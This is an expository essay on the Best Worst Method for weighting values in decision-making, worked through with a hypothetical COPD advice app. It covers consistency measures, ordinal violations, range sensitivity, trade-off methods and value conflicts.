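The patient rated well-being 2 times as important as autonomy and autonomy 5 times as important as available care. Together, these answers make well-being 10 times as important as available care, but the patient rated it only 8 times as important. The linear model divides this discrepancy among the three comparisons so that each is off by the same amount, $\xi$. If $w_B$, $w_A$ and $w_W$ are the weights of well-being, autonomy and available care, the best compromise satisfies $w_B = 2w_A - \xi$, $w_A = 5w_W - \xi$ and $w_B = 8w_W + \xi$. This gives $w_W = 2\xi$, $w_A = 9\xi$ and $w_B = 17\xi$. The weights add up to 1, so $28\xi = 1$ and $\xi$ is about 0.036. Well-being gets 17/28, autonomy 9/28 and available care 2/28.

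The nonlinear model gives slightly different weights:

| | Patient's answer | Nonlinear model | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being relative to autonomy | 2 | 1.74 | 1.89 |
| Well-being relative to available care | 8 | 8.26 | 8.50 |
| Autonomy relative to available care | 5 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| Weight of well-being | | 0.590 | 0.607 |
| Weight of autonomy | | 0.339 | 0.321 |
| Weight of available care | | 0.071 | 0.071 |

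In the nonlinear model, all three ratios differ from the patient's answers by the same amount, 0.26. The linear model stays closer to the 2 but is off by 0.5 on both the 8 and the 5. This happens because multiplying out the fractions also multiplies each misfit by the weight of the less important criterion in the pair. Available care has a small weight, so misfits in comparisons with it count less.

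If the patient changes her 5 to a 4, the contradiction disappears, since 2 × 4 = 8. Both models then give weights of 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13, or 0.615, 0.308 and 0.077. None of these differs from the linear model's earlier weights by more than 0.014, so her contradiction made little difference.

Other researchers have proposed minimising the sum of the misfits instead of the largest one. In the linear model, this would match the patient's 2 and 8 exactly but not her 5, producing the same weights as if she had answered 4. Minimising the largest misfit makes the weights depart a little from every answer. Rezaei prefers this because a good overall fit can hide one answer that the weights contradict badly.

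### Measuring contradictions

Rezaei's original consistency ratio divides ξ from the nonlinear model by the largest value ξ could take. When the best criterion gets an 8 over the worst, that maximum is 4.47. It occurs if someone also gives the best criterion an 8 over another criterion, and gives that criterion an 8 over the worst. The patient's ratio is 0.258/4.47, or about 0.06, on a scale from 0 (no contradiction) to 1 (the greatest possible contradiction).

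Liang, Brunelli and Rezaei (2020), in *Consistency issues in the best worst method*, point out that one can only calculate this ratio after collecting all the answers and solving the model, and that it does not show which answer caused the trouble. They propose a ratio that comes straight from the answers. For each criterion j, it is:

$$|a_{Bj} \times a_{jW} - a_{BW}| \, / \, (a_{BW}^2 - a_{BW})$$

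The ratio for the whole set of answers is the highest result for any criterion. For autonomy, the result is |2 × 5 − 8|/(64 − 8) = 2/56, or about 0.036. (The linear model's ξ has the same value here by coincidence.) In simulations with three to nine criteria, the two consistency ratios had a correlation of at least 0.979, so they are practically interchangeable. Software can calculate the newer one while the person is still answering.

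Liang and colleagues illustrate it with someone choosing a car, for whom price matters most and style least:

| | Price | Quality | Comfort | Safety | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of price relative to this criterion | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Importance of this criterion relative to style | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Consistency ratio | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0 |

Comfort has the highest ratio, so the buyer should reconsider her answers about comfort first. They also contradict her answers about safety. She said price is 4 times as important as comfort and 3 times as important as safety, which ranks safety above comfort. But she also said comfort is 4 times as important as style and safety only 2 times, which ranks comfort above safety. Her answers are therefore not what Liang and colleagues call ordinally consistent, meaning that both lists put the criteria in the same order.

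They used this property to decide how high a consistency ratio may be. For each of 49 combinations of scale and number of criteria, they generated 10,000 random sets of answers that were ordinally consistent and 10,000 that were not. The consistent sets tended to have lower ratios, but the two groups overlapped. They set each threshold so that the share of consistent sets wrongly rejected equaled the share of inconsistent sets wrongly accepted. When the best criterion is rated 8 against the worst, the threshold for the newer ratio is 0.131 with three criteria and 0.296 with five. With nine criteria and a rating of 9, it is 0.366.

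These thresholds are lenient. The car buyer's 0.14 is well below 0.296, so her answers pass even though they are inconsistent about whether comfort or safety matters more. Aerial's patient could have given autonomy anything from 1 to 7 over available care and stayed below 0.131. In the linear model, the weight of autonomy would be 0.25 for an answer of 1 and 0.34 for an answer of 7, which might well change the advice the app gives her.

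AHP has a stricter rule of thumb. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (Csató and Bozóki, 2026) explains that Saaty accepted a person's answers if their inconsistency was less than a tenth of the average for random answers. Some BWM studies have adopted this threshold of 0.1. Rezaei calls this inappropriate because acceptable values in BWM depend on the scale and the number of criteria.

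### Consistent answers can still be wrong

A consistency ratio compares a person's answers with one another, and the thresholds for judging that ratio come from random numbers. Neither shows whether the weights match what the person cares about. For example, a patient who takes "available care" to mean more appointments for herself can answer with perfect consistency, but her weights will be based on a different question from the one she was asked.

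Correcting a contradiction can even make the weights less accurate. Suppose that for our patient well-being is really 1.6 times as important as autonomy, and that her 8 and 5 are exactly right. Her true weights are then 0.571, 0.357 and 0.071. The scale has no 1.6, so she rounds it to 2, and the app reports a contradiction. She could remove it by changing the 2 to 1.6, the 8 to 10, or the 5 to 4, but only the 4 is on the scale. So she changes the 5, although it was right, and the weight of autonomy falls from 0.321 to 0.308, further from the true 0.357.

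A warning is still useful if it makes her think again about what she meant, but less so if she just looks for the number that makes it go away.

### The comparison with AHP

In his 2015 test with mobile phones, Rezaei compared BWM with AHP on four measures: the consistency ratio, "minimum violation" (how often the weights reverse a stated preference), "total deviation" (how far the ratios between the weights are from the stated comparisons) and one he called conformity. BWM did significantly better on all four. He concluded that BWM produces more consistent comparisons and therefore more reliable results.

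The first part of that conclusion is partly arithmetic, because fewer comparisons leave fewer opportunities for contradiction. Csató and Bozóki's figures show how large this effect is. On Saaty's index, random answers for six criteria have an average inconsistency of 1.249 if all 15 comparisons are present. If six are missing, as in BWM, and the gaps are filled with the values that best fit the other answers, the average falls to 0.510, even though the answers are still random. The two methods' consistency ratios also measure different things, since Saaty's compares inconsistency with the average for random answers and Rezaei's compares it with the largest possible contradiction.

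BWM might still help people answer more consistently, as Rezaei argues, because they know the range before they start. A study could separate this effect from that of asking fewer questions by having people make all the comparisons in both orders and calculating the inconsistency of the same 2n − 3 answers each time.

The inference from consistency to reliability is weaker, for the reasons given above. Liang and colleagues also checked the data from the original BWM work and found that only 24.4% of the sets of answers were ordinally consistent. Their definition is strict, since a tie in one list but not in the other counts as a violation. Even so, about three quarters of these decision-makers gave answers that did not establish the order of their criteria, let alone the ratios between them.

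### Several sets of weights from the same answers

The nonlinear model minimises only the largest misfit. The most contradictory answers determine how large that misfit must be, so other weights may be able to vary without changing it.

Suppose the patient adds privacy to her three values. She gives well-being a 4 over privacy, and privacy a 2 over available care. These answers are consistent with her 8, because 4 × 2 = 8. Her answers about autonomy still contradict each other, so ξ remains 0.258, and the model allows misfits of that size for privacy too. The weight of privacy can therefore be anything from 0.122 to 0.136, and all these solutions are equally good under the model. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *An analytical framework for the best–worst method* that inconsistent answers always produce a single solution when there are three criteria, but may produce several when there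 are more.

Rezaei's first remedy was to calculate the lowest and highest possible weight of each criterion and report the range. The range shows what the answers leave open, but an app that has to calculate a score needs a single number. His second remedy, the linear model, gives privacy a weight of 0.138, just outside the nonlinear model's range. Wu and colleagues criticise the linear model for this sort of change, because it has a different objective and does not just choose among the nonlinear model's solutions. They instead choose the nonlinear solution in which the misfits for each criterion are as small as possible, which would give privacy a weight of about 0.127.

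These figures are close enough that a designer could reasonably use any of them. The choice matters only if a difference of a hundredth in a weight could change the decision.

### Weights that reverse the stated order

A more serious problem, which researchers call an ordinal violation, is that the calculation can give the highest weight to a criterion that the decision-maker did not name as the most important. Suppose a patient names well-being as her most important value. She says it is 2 times as important as autonomy and 6 times as important as available care, but that autonomy is 9 times as important as available care. The nonlinear model then gives autonomy a higher weight (0.494) than well-being (0.444).

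The reversal happens because the nonlinear model treats a misfit of 1.1 the same wherever it occurs. Subtracting 1.1 from the 9 leaves 7.9, so autonomy is still far more important than available care, but subtracting it from the 2 leaves 0.9, which reverses the preference. The linear model counts an error in the comparison with autonomy more heavily and gives well-being a weight of 0.563 and autonomy 0.375.

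Csató (2024), in *The logarithmic least squares priorities and ordinal violations in the best-worst method*, cites a simulation by Tu, Wu and Pedrycz, who generated 10,000 random sets of answers for six criteria. Ordinal violations occurred in 14.97% of cases with the nonlinear model, 0.95% with the linear one, and 19.24% with a third version of BWM, proposed by Brunelli and Rezaei in 2019, that measures misfits as proportions. People's answers are presumably more consistent than random ones, so the rates in practice should be lower. Csató suggests studying a large collection of real answers to find out.

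He recommends calculating the weights by logarithmic least squares instead. This method minimises the sum of the squared differences between the logarithm of each answer and the logarithm of the corresponding ratio of weights. Errors are therefore measured proportionally, so a ratio of 1 where the person answered 2 counts as much as a ratio of 4 where she answered 8. For the patient who answered 2, 8 and 5, the method gives weights of 0.604, 0.326 and 0.070.

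The simulation found no ordinal violations with this method. Csató showed that they can occur, but only in 56 of the 134,217,728 possible sets of answers for six criteria (assuming that no criterion ties with the best or the worst). In one of them, the best criterion gets only a 2 over each of the others, including the worst, while one of the others gets a 9 over the worst. He also proved that violations cannot occur with up to 26 criteria if no other answer is higher than the one for best over worst. Survey software could enforce this by rejecting any higher number. A patient who wanted to give autonomy a 9 after giving well-being a 6 would then have to reconsider while she still remembered what she meant.

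### The 1–9 scale

Rezaei discusses two long-standing criticisms of Saaty's scale, which also apply to BWM. One is that people understand the verbal labels differently. Two patients with the same opinions may get different weights if one expresses "moderately more important" as a 3 and the other as a 2. For example, answers of 3, 9 and 3 give well-being a weight of 0.69, while answers of 2, 4 and 2 give it 0.57. Both sets of answers are perfectly consistent, so the consistency ratio cannot reveal the difference.

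The scale is also too coarse for close preferences and too short for very strong ones. With three values and consistent answers, the least important value must get at least 1/19 of the total weight (about 0.05), because neither of the others can be more than nine times as important. A patient who does not care at all about the pressure on the health service therefore cannot give it a weight of zero.

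Rezaei replies that Saaty intended the scale for criteria whose importance differs by no more than about a factor of ten, and that alternative scales have not done systematically better in typical applications. He advises researchers to explain the labels carefully and to check whether their conclusions survive small changes in the answers. This defence is reasonable for criteria such as the price and style of a car, but less convincing for moral values, because some people may think that one value should always take priority, and no ratio from 1 to 9 can express that.

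### Anchoring and equal weights

People's numerical judgements tend to depend too much on the first reference point they encounter, a bias psychologists call anchoring. Rezaei claims that BWM counteracts this bias. People underestimate the other criteria when they compare them with the best one and overestimate them when they compare them with the worst. The calculation uses both sets of answers, so the errors should offset each other.

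The patient's first set of answers fits this account. If she underestimated autonomy relative to well-being, her 2 is too high, and if she overestimated it relative to available care, her 5 is too high. That would explain why their product, 10, exceeds her 8. Both models correct this by lowering the two ratios, but the errors cancel only if they are about equally large, and nothing in the calculation ensures that they are. Anyone with a collection of real answers could test the account by checking whether the product of the two answers about a criterion exceeds the answer for best over worst more often than it falls short.

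People who assign weights directly also tend to make them nearly equal. Rezaei argues that BWM counteracts this equalizing bias because respondents must first name a best and a worst criterion. This requirement could also push people to report differences they don't feel. But in BWM, unlike in best–worst scaling, someone who considers all her values equally important can answer 1 throughout and get equal weights.

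Splitting bias occurs when a value gets more weight because designers have divided it into parts. If Aerial's designers replaced well-being with breathing, sleep and mood, patients would probably give the three together more weight than they had given well-being alone. Rezaei's solution is to compare the broad values first and then the parts within each.

He cites several experiments to support these claims, including his own work on equalizing and splitting bias. He also invented the method, and he lists behavioural validation as a task for future research.

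### BWM after ten years

Rezaei counted 3,157 publications on applications and extensions of BWM up to December 2025, and cites a review of 60 applications in health. He believes most studies use the linear model, because it is easy to run and gives a single answer, although researchers cite the nonlinear one more often. The many variants include a Bayesian version for groups and others for people who are unsure of their answers.

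The standard models assume that criteria do not interact, so a gain in autonomy is worth the same however ill the patient is. She might disagree, since being left in peace at home is worth less to someone who can hardly breathe. A "nonadditive" version allows for such interactions, but respondents must also say whether each pair of criteria reinforce each other, overlap or are unrelated. This brings back the n(n − 1)/2 judgements that BWM was meant to avoid, although these need no numbers and "unknown" is an acceptable answer.

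The standard questions also leave out the amounts that a trade-off rate depends on, such as the number of breathless days. When weights must express trade-offs, Rezaei recommends a variant called the Best-Worst Tradeoff method.

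## How do weights decide between actions, and when should values not be traded off?

Suppose a COPD patient's readings have worsened, and Aerial can advise her either to see her doctor today ("referral") or to stay at home and take extra medication ("home care"). The table shows an imaginary score for each option on each of her three values, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The weights were calculated from her answers using the linear Best Worst Method (BWM).

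| | Well-being | Autonomy | Available care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.607 | 0.321 | 0.071 |
| Referral | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Home care | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Referral is better for her lungs, while home care leaves her more independent and saves the surgery an appointment. To choose between them, the app also needs a decision rule, a procedure for turning weights and scores into a choice.

### Adding up or going down the list

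The usual rule is the weighted sum. The app multiplies each score by the weight of the value and adds up the results. Home care gets 0.686 and referral 0.621, so the app advises the patient to stay at home. (These totals use the unrounded weights, 17/28, 9/28 and 2/28.)

The weighted sum is a compensatory rule, meaning that a gain in one value can make up for a loss in another. Choosing home care lowers the well-being score by 0.2, which reduces the weighted sum by 0.121. It also raises the autonomy score by 0.4, which adds 0.129, so the gain in autonomy alone is just enough to make up for the loss.

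The result is fairly close. Referral would win if the weight of well-being were above 0.70 (with the other two weights kept in the same proportion), or if home care scored less than about 0.49 for well-being. Value questionnaires don't supply these scores, so doctors or designers have to estimate them, and a mistake in the scores can change the advice as easily as a mistake in the weights.

A weighted sum also assumes that the values do not interact, as Brunelli, Liang and Rezaei (2026) explain in *Best-Worst Disaggregation*. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) checked this by having people adjust two imaginary apartments until both were equally attractive, then changing a third feature in the same way for both and asking whether the apartments were still equally attractive. If a patient no longer finds two options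 equally attractive after such a change, no set of weights will describe her preferences correctly.

Another rule is strict priority. The app compares the options on the most important value and considers the next value only if they tie. Referral wins here, 0.8 to 0.6, and would still win if home care scored 0.79. The best-known example in philosophy is John Rawls's theory of justice, which Petersen (2021) discusses in *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*. Rawls held that a society may never violate basic liberties, such as freedom of speech, for the sake of other values, such as equal opportunity.

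Strict priority requires only a ranking, so the patient never has to say how many times more important one value is than another. But even a tiny difference in the top value then decides the choice. A doctor's examination nearly always lowers the risk a little, so an app that puts well-being strictly first would refer almost everybody, and the patient's views on autonomy would hardly ever matter.

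Designers could treat small differences as ties, but this can leave every option losing to another. Suppose options A, B and C score 0.60, 0.56 and 0.52 for well-being, and C is best for autonomy and A is worst. The app treats differences in well-being below 0.05 as ties and uses autonomy to break them. Then B beats A on autonomy, C beats B on autonomy, and A beats C on well-being, so whichever option the app recommends, it would rate another as better.

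A combined rule first removes options that fail minimum requirements, then uses the weighted sum to choose among the rest. If the minimum for well-being is 0.7, only referral remains, but if it is 0.5, both options remain and home care is chosen because its weighted sum is higher.

### Why a weight needs a range

Now suppose the designers redraw the well-being scale to cover only the patient's two options. Referral is better for her lungs, so it scores 1 and home care scores 0. The patient, her options and the weights are the same as before, but referral now wins by 0.743 to 0.321.

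The mistake is keeping the old weights after changing the scale. The new well-being scale covers only a fifth of the old one, so moving from the bottom to the top of it should count for a fifth as much relative to the other values. The correct weights are 0.236 for well-being, 0.625 for autonomy and 0.139 for available care. With these weights, home care again scores higher, 0.625 to 0.5.

So "well-being is the most important value" has no fixed meaning until someone says how much well-being is at stake. The patient's choice of least important value also depends on how much is at stake. If she thinks of available care as the one appointment she would take up, she will probably put it last. If she imagines a region where nobody can get a doctor in an emergency, she might put it first. In BWM, she is usually asked how many times as important one value is as another, without being told which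 case to imagine. Brunelli and colleagues, who include BWM's inventor, acknowledge this gap. People using BWM judge relative importance, but in the theory behind the weighted sum, the ratio between two weights is a rate at which one thing can replace another.

Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines value trade-offs by the amounts gained and lost, not by importance in general. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, reports that Keeney had earlier called insensitivity to ranges "the most common critical mistake". Baron observes that people readily rank health above money without asking how much of each is at stake. He cites a study in which people said they would pay only 20% more for a car safety device that prevented 12 injuries per 100,000 people than for one that prevented 4.

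### Do people adjust their weights?

The problem would be harmless if people adjusted their weights whenever the range changed. Gregory Fischer tested this in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). In one comparison, which Baron describes, people considered job offers with salaries from $25,000 to $35,000. Some saw holidays ranging from 10 to 20 days, while others saw a range of 5 to 25 days. The second range is twice as wide, so the weight of holidays relative to salary should double. When Fischer simply asked how important the ranges were, that relative weight did not increase at all.

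Researchers use a range sensitivity index to measure how fully people adjust their weights when an attribute's range changes. The index is 1 if they adjust fully and 0 if they don't adjust at all. Monat (2009) collected the results of earlier studies in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*. Fischer's direct questions about importance had an index of 0.12, while methods that made people compare specific changes had indices between 0.62 and 0.78. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber also found that people adjusted too little with both methods tested, with an average index of 0.34.

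Adjusting a weight partway may not be enough. On the redrawn scale, the correct weight of well-being for Aerial's patient is 0.236, and home care wins only if the weight is below 0.321. If she lowered it from 0.607 only halfway to the correct figure, to about 0.42, the app would still send her to the doctor.

Monat gives an example of a buyer choosing between three cars, who puts 0.7 of the weight on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. The cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, so price hardly distinguishes them, and the most expensive, an Accord, is the best in every other respect. But if the cheapest, a Cavalier, scores 10 for price and the Accord scores 0, the Cavalier wins by 7.0 to 3.0. (Monat prints 0.3 for the Accord, evidently a slip.) He also gives the weights of a buyer who adjusts for the narrow price range as much as people did with one of Fischer's better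 methods. The Cavalier still wins with those weights, by about 5.1 to 4.9, although full adjustment would put the Accord far ahead.

People sometimes take the range into account. Monat mentions a study by Goldstein in which students gave rent a different weight when the range of rents changed. But Beattie and Baron found that the range had no effect in five of six experiments, and the exception used unfamiliar scales that people could interpret only by looking at the range. They suspected that people have "true weights" that do not depend on context, perhaps for moral reasons. Stewart and Ely, who studied pollution control, similarly concluded that the weights they collected seemed to express "general values or attitudes toward the criteria, not specific tradeoffs among them".

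Schwartz designed his value questionnaires to measure priorities that hold across situations. If people's general priorities are as stable as these experiments suggest, the questionnaires may measure them well, but a weighted sum needs something other than these general priorities.

Monat's solution is to fix the ends of each scale according to what the decision-maker has experienced or can imagine. On a scale from $6,000 (0 points) to $4,000 (10 points), televisions costing $5,200 and $5,050 score 4 and 4.75. If those two prices set the ends of the scale, the televisions would score 0 and 10. Aerial needs fixed scales anyway, because nobody can redo the weights for each patient every morning.

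But Monat combines these scales with ordinary importance weights, which works only if the patient has the same range in mind as the designers. Telling her where the scales begin and end would be safer. Monat worries that asking about ranges on top of a fixed scale would correct for range twice. It would if the question were about a different range, but if it is about the two ends of the fixed scale, the weight and the scores refer to the same range.

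### Asking about amounts

Swing weighting derives weights by comparing improvements. A patient imagines a year in which every measure is at its worst level, with 20 breathless days, ten compulsory doctor's visits and a ten-day wait for anyone who needs an appointment. She can improve one measure to its best level, which is no breathless days, no compulsory visits or a two-day wait. She chooses the breathless days, so that improvement, or swing, gets 100 points. She then rates the other two swings relative to it. If she gives them 50 and 10 points, dividing each score by the total of 160 gives weights of 0.625, 0.313 and 0.063.

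Dividing by the total is safe here because zero points means that a swing makes no difference to her. If the designers change a range, she is rating a different swing, so her points can change too. Fischer's results suggest that the points will not change quite enough.

Swing weighting collects too few answers to show whether the patient contradicts herself. Liang, Brunelli and Rezaei (2022) therefore combined questions about amounts with the two sets of comparisons from BWM. In *Best-Worst Tradeoff method*, the decision-maker adjusts imaginary options until two of them are equally good.

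The patient might first compare three imaginary years, each with one value at its best level and the other two at their worst. She likes the year without breathless days most and the year with the short wait least, so well-being is her best criterion and available care her worst. The interviewer then describes a year with 20 breathless days and no compulsory visits, and asks how many breathless days would make a year with ten visits just as good. She says ten. This means avoiding all ten visits is worth as much to her as avoiding ten breathless days, which is half the range, so autonomy has half the weight of well-being.

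She likewise says that the shorter wait is worth as much as avoiding 2.5 breathless days (an eighth of the range) or two visits (a fifth of the range). Her answers correspond to ratios of 2, 8 and 5, as in ordinary BWM, and the linear model gives the same weights of 0.607, 0.321 and 0.071.

These weights now have a clear meaning, and so does the contradiction in her answers. Avoiding ten visits is worth ten breathless days to her, so avoiding two visits should be worth two breathless days. But she also said that the shorter wait is worth the same as avoiding two visits and the same as 2.5 breathless days. Deciding whether she meant 2 or 2.5 days is easier for her than deciding whether "strongly more important" should have been a 4.

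The weights also change when the range changes. If the worst case is only ten breathless days, she can still say that avoiding ten visits is worth as much as avoiding ten breathless days. Those ten days are now the whole range for well-being, so autonomy gets the same weight as well-being.

The calculation above assumes that all breathless days are equally bad. The full method includes questions about midpoints to check this. If going from 20 days to 12 is worth as much to her as going from 12 to none, 12 days gets a score of 0.5.

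Liang and colleagues tried the method with an expert who compared seven European ports on six criteria. She ranked handling charges first and customs service last. Some of her answers implied conflicting orders of the criteria, so the researchers told her which ones and showed her acceptable ranges for new answers. She changed three answers, one of them from three container terminals to 1.8, which removed the conflicts in order. It is hard to tell how much she reconsidered her priorities and how much she followed the ranges.

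The case also shows that errors can arise after the weights are set. Liang and colleagues report that Rotterdam came first with a score of 0.87, but the weights they print give Rotterdam 0.60 and Gdańsk 0.61, which is practically a tie. Giving customs service a weight of about 0.34 instead of 0.03 reproduces their totals, so Rotterdam seems to have won because the least important criterion was mistakenly given too much weight. No consistency ratio would catch this, because it checks only the expert's answers, not the later calculations.

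### Trade-off questions have biases too

Answers about amounts can still depend on how one asks. Sun and colleagues had 336 people in six European countries judge apartments by rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops. They calculated three sets of weights, one from comparisons with each person's most important feature, one from comparisons with the least important feature, and one from both.

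| Comparisons used | Most important feature | Middle feature | Least important feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the most important | 0.592 | 0.272 | 0.135 |
| With the least important | 0.553 | 0.331 | 0.116 |
| Both (Best-Worst Tradeoff) | 0.581 | 0.299 | 0.116 |

The researchers attribute the difference between the first two rows to anchoring. People start from the worst level of the feature they are adjusting and do not move far enough from it. This distorts the weights in opposite directions depending on which feature they adjust, so using both sets of comparisons should cancel part of the error.

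The combined weights for the most important and middle features lie between the others, but this is expected from a model that fits both sets of answers. (With three features, the weights in the second and third rows of the last column must be the same.) Nobody knows these people's true weights, so the experiment cannot show that the combined weights are more accurate. It does show that the choice of reference matters, especially for individuals. One person's weight for the middle feature differed by 0.66 between the two sets of comparisons.

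The questions are also demanding. The researchers excluded 68 of the 404 people who finished the questionnaire, about one in six, because they gave answers outside the permitted ranges or the same value for every midpoint. The participants were recruited online and were mostly under 35 and well educated. Patients who are older and short of breath may find the questions even harder.

Another problem Baron found is that people judge a change in proportion to the total. He asked 53 people how much more they would pay for a CD player or a television if it saved them travelling time. Cutting the journey from an hour and a half to half an hour was worth about $16 an hour when they were buying a $90 CD player, but about $29 an hour for the same hour saved when they were buying a $270 television. A COPD patient might similarly care more about avoiding one breathless day if she expects three of them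 than if she expects thirty. This may be a mistake, or the few good days left in a bad month may matter differently to her, and an interviewer would have to ask her to find out.

### Why questionnaire scores are not weights

Dividing value questionnaire scores by their total gives weights that depend on how the answer boxes are numbered, though designers may be tempted to do this because trade-off interviews take time. If a patient rates well-being 6 and autonomy 3 on the Schwartz Value Survey, her weights are 0.667 and 0.333. If every box were numbered two higher, ticking the same boxes would give her weights of 0.615 and 0.385.

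This can change the advice even though the patient ticks the same two boxes each time. Leaving available care aside, the first pair of weights gives referral and home care the same total, while the second favours home care. If the boxes had started at −2 instead of −1, her ratings would be 5 and 2, and referral would have the higher total.

Centring the scores does not help, because they then add up to zero and cannot be divided by their total. Ordinary best–worst scores have a similar problem because they run from −1 to 1. The square root of the ratio of best to worst picks avoids this problem, but it still gives no information about breathless days or doctor's visits.

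The questionnaires are still useful before the weighing begins. They can show which values a group of patients cares about enough to justify a longer interview, or help designers notice that two groups have very different priorities.

### When no option is better

Trade-off questions assume that some number of breathless days would make two options equally good. Some philosophers doubt that such a number always exists.

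In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. One can test for this by slightly improving one option. Suppose the patient cannot say whether referral or home care is better for her, and the app then adds an evening phone call from a nurse to the home care. If the original options were equally good, the call should make home care better, so if she still cannot say which is better, they were not equal.

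A weighted sum cannot represent this, because it gives every option a number, and if two numbers are not equal, one is larger. If Raz is right about the patient's choice, the figures 0.686 and 0.621 are more precise than her values are.

Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two options may be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal. For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other. They are not equals either, because a slightly more creative Mozart would still not clearly be more creative than Michelangelo. But Mozart was certainly more creative than a very bad sculptor. If we imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that ends with Michelangelo, it is hard to believe that one small improvement could make comparison with Mozart impossible. Chang concludes that the two are "on a par", a fourth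 relation besides better, worse and equal. Atay Kozlovski has applied the idea to value conflicts in design.

A less radical explanation is that the patient does not know what she prefers. Another, suggested by John Broome, is that "better for her" is vague, with no sharp boundary. The small-improvement test cannot distinguish between these explanations, since she would hesitate in each case.

For an app, they lead to much the same practical advice. Designers could calculate which option scores highest for every set of weights that fits the patient's answers reasonably well. If home care scores highest for all of them, the app can recommend it. If the weight of well-being could be anything from 0.55 to 0.75, each option scores highest for some of the weights, and the app could describe both and let the patient choose. This also respects her autonomy, though it works poorly if she is too ill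 to choose or if the choice affects other people.

Petersen reaches a related view by asking what should happen when ethical guidelines for AI conflict. His example is software that judges use in sentencing to predict whether an offender will commit further crimes. One program may be more accurate than another, but its maker keeps its workings secret. Some such conflicts are superficial, because they disappear once people specify what the values require. If transparency does not require the company to show every detail to everybody, the more accurate program might satisfy it.

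If the conflict remains, Petersen thinks decision-makers should accept that it may be irresolvable, with neither choice morally better than the other. He admits that people may disagree about whether a conflict is irresolvable or just hard, and that somebody still has to decide. His answer is democratic deliberation in which everyone affected is heard.

Petersen rejects a ranking of values as impractical, partly because he found no detailed one for AI. The closest, a European Commission document, seemed to put human flourishing, progress and innovation above values such as privacy, but didn't order the values within either group. The lack of a detailed ranking is a weak objection, since somebody could write a complete one. But even that ranking, if strict, would let a tiny difference in the top value outweigh any difference in the values below it.

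Petersen also considers value monism, the view that only one value matters in itself. A utilitarian would ask which advice produces the most well-being and value autonomy only as a means to it. Petersen replies that people would still disagree about what well-being is and what promotes it. A designer who accepted monism would still have to estimate how much a patient's independence contributes to her well-being, which is no easier than asking her for a trade-off rate.

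### Trade-offs that people refuse to make

Some people can compare two options but think it wrong to do so. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a trade-off "taboo" if it sets something people hold sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money. He calls a trade-off between two sacred things "tragic".

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and colleagues had people judge a hospital administrator who could save a sick boy or spend a million dollars on other hospital needs. People disapproved more if he thought about the choice for a long time, even if he then saved the boy. When he had to choose between two sick boys, people thought better of him if he took his time.

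The wording of Aerial's values could make the same difference. If designers ask how many breathless days a patient would accept to reduce "pressure on healthcare", she may feel that they are putting a price on her health and refuse to answer. If they explain that another patient would get the appointment, the trade-off looks tragic rather than taboo. The second description is more accurate where appointments are scarce, but it would be manipulative if reducing the pressure only saved money.

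People's refusal to make a trade-off is evidence about what they find acceptable, but it does not show that the trade-off is wrong. A health service with a limited budget has to decide which treatments to pay for, and any decision implies an exchange between money and health. Baron suggests making this exchange explicit by finding out the most that citizens think should be spent on a year of life. Someone who objects to all such exchanges would have to explain how the service should spend its budget instead.

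The Best Worst Method (BWM) has no good way to record a refusal to trade one value for another, since a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh even a preference rated 9, the top of its scale. A patient who thinks nobody should ever trade her breathing for convenience is asking for a constraint rather than a high weight.

### Constraints first, weights afterwards

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel describes a way to combine constraints with trade-offs, which he calls satisficing. Designers set a minimum acceptable level for each value and make trade-offs only above those levels. Van de Kaa and colleagues, including van de Poel, explain that this approach does not specify how to make those trade-offs, and they propose BWM for that step.

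The table shows what happens to the patient's two options under different minimum scores. Whenever both remain, the original weighted sum chooses between them.

| Minimum score | Options that remain | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for well-being | Both | Home care |
| 0.7 for well-being | Referral | Referral |
| 0.5 for autonomy | Home care | Home care |
| 0.7 for well-being and 0.5 for autonomy | None | None |

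In three of the four cases, the thresholds alone determine the result, and the weights have no effect. Whoever sets the thresholds may therefore have more influence on the advice than all the patients who answered questions about their priorities. In the last case, no option meets both thresholds, so the designers need a rule for what to do. They could relax one of the thresholds or add an option, such as a video call with a nurse, that might score well enough on both values.

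Designers should also set the thresholds first, then draw the scales above them, and only then ask patients about trade-offs, because a threshold changes the range. Suppose the minimum for well-being is 0.5 and the designers score only the surplus, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1. Referral's score for well-being falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and home care's from 0.6 to 0.2. If the designers leave the other scales and all the weights unchanged, referral wins by 0.5 to 0.443, although both options met the threshold and home care had won before. The new scale covers half the old range, so the weight on well-being should be halved relative to the other weights, and home care then wins again.

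Someone with COPD always has some risk of a flare-up, so a rule that home care must never lead to a serious one would exclude home care altogether. A usable constraint has to specify an acceptable risk, for instance by having the app refer everyone whose risk is above 5%. The designers are then back to deciding where to put Aerial's threshold, so even a constraint that patients experience as absolute includes a trade-off that somebody made beforehand.

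## What have designers found when they ranked values for a real system?

Van de Kaa and colleagues studied which values matter most for people's acceptance of smart meters. They distinguished three kinds of acceptance and drew up a list of values for each. Sociopolitical acceptance is the most general kind and includes support for the policies behind a technology. Market acceptance means that companies and customers adopt it, and household acceptance means that people are willing to have it in their homes.

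The researchers started each list from one key paper. They went through the papers it cited and the papers that cited it, added every value they found, stated or implied, and stopped once the arguments began to repeat. Three specialists with at least four years' experience of smart meters or smart grids then checked the lists.

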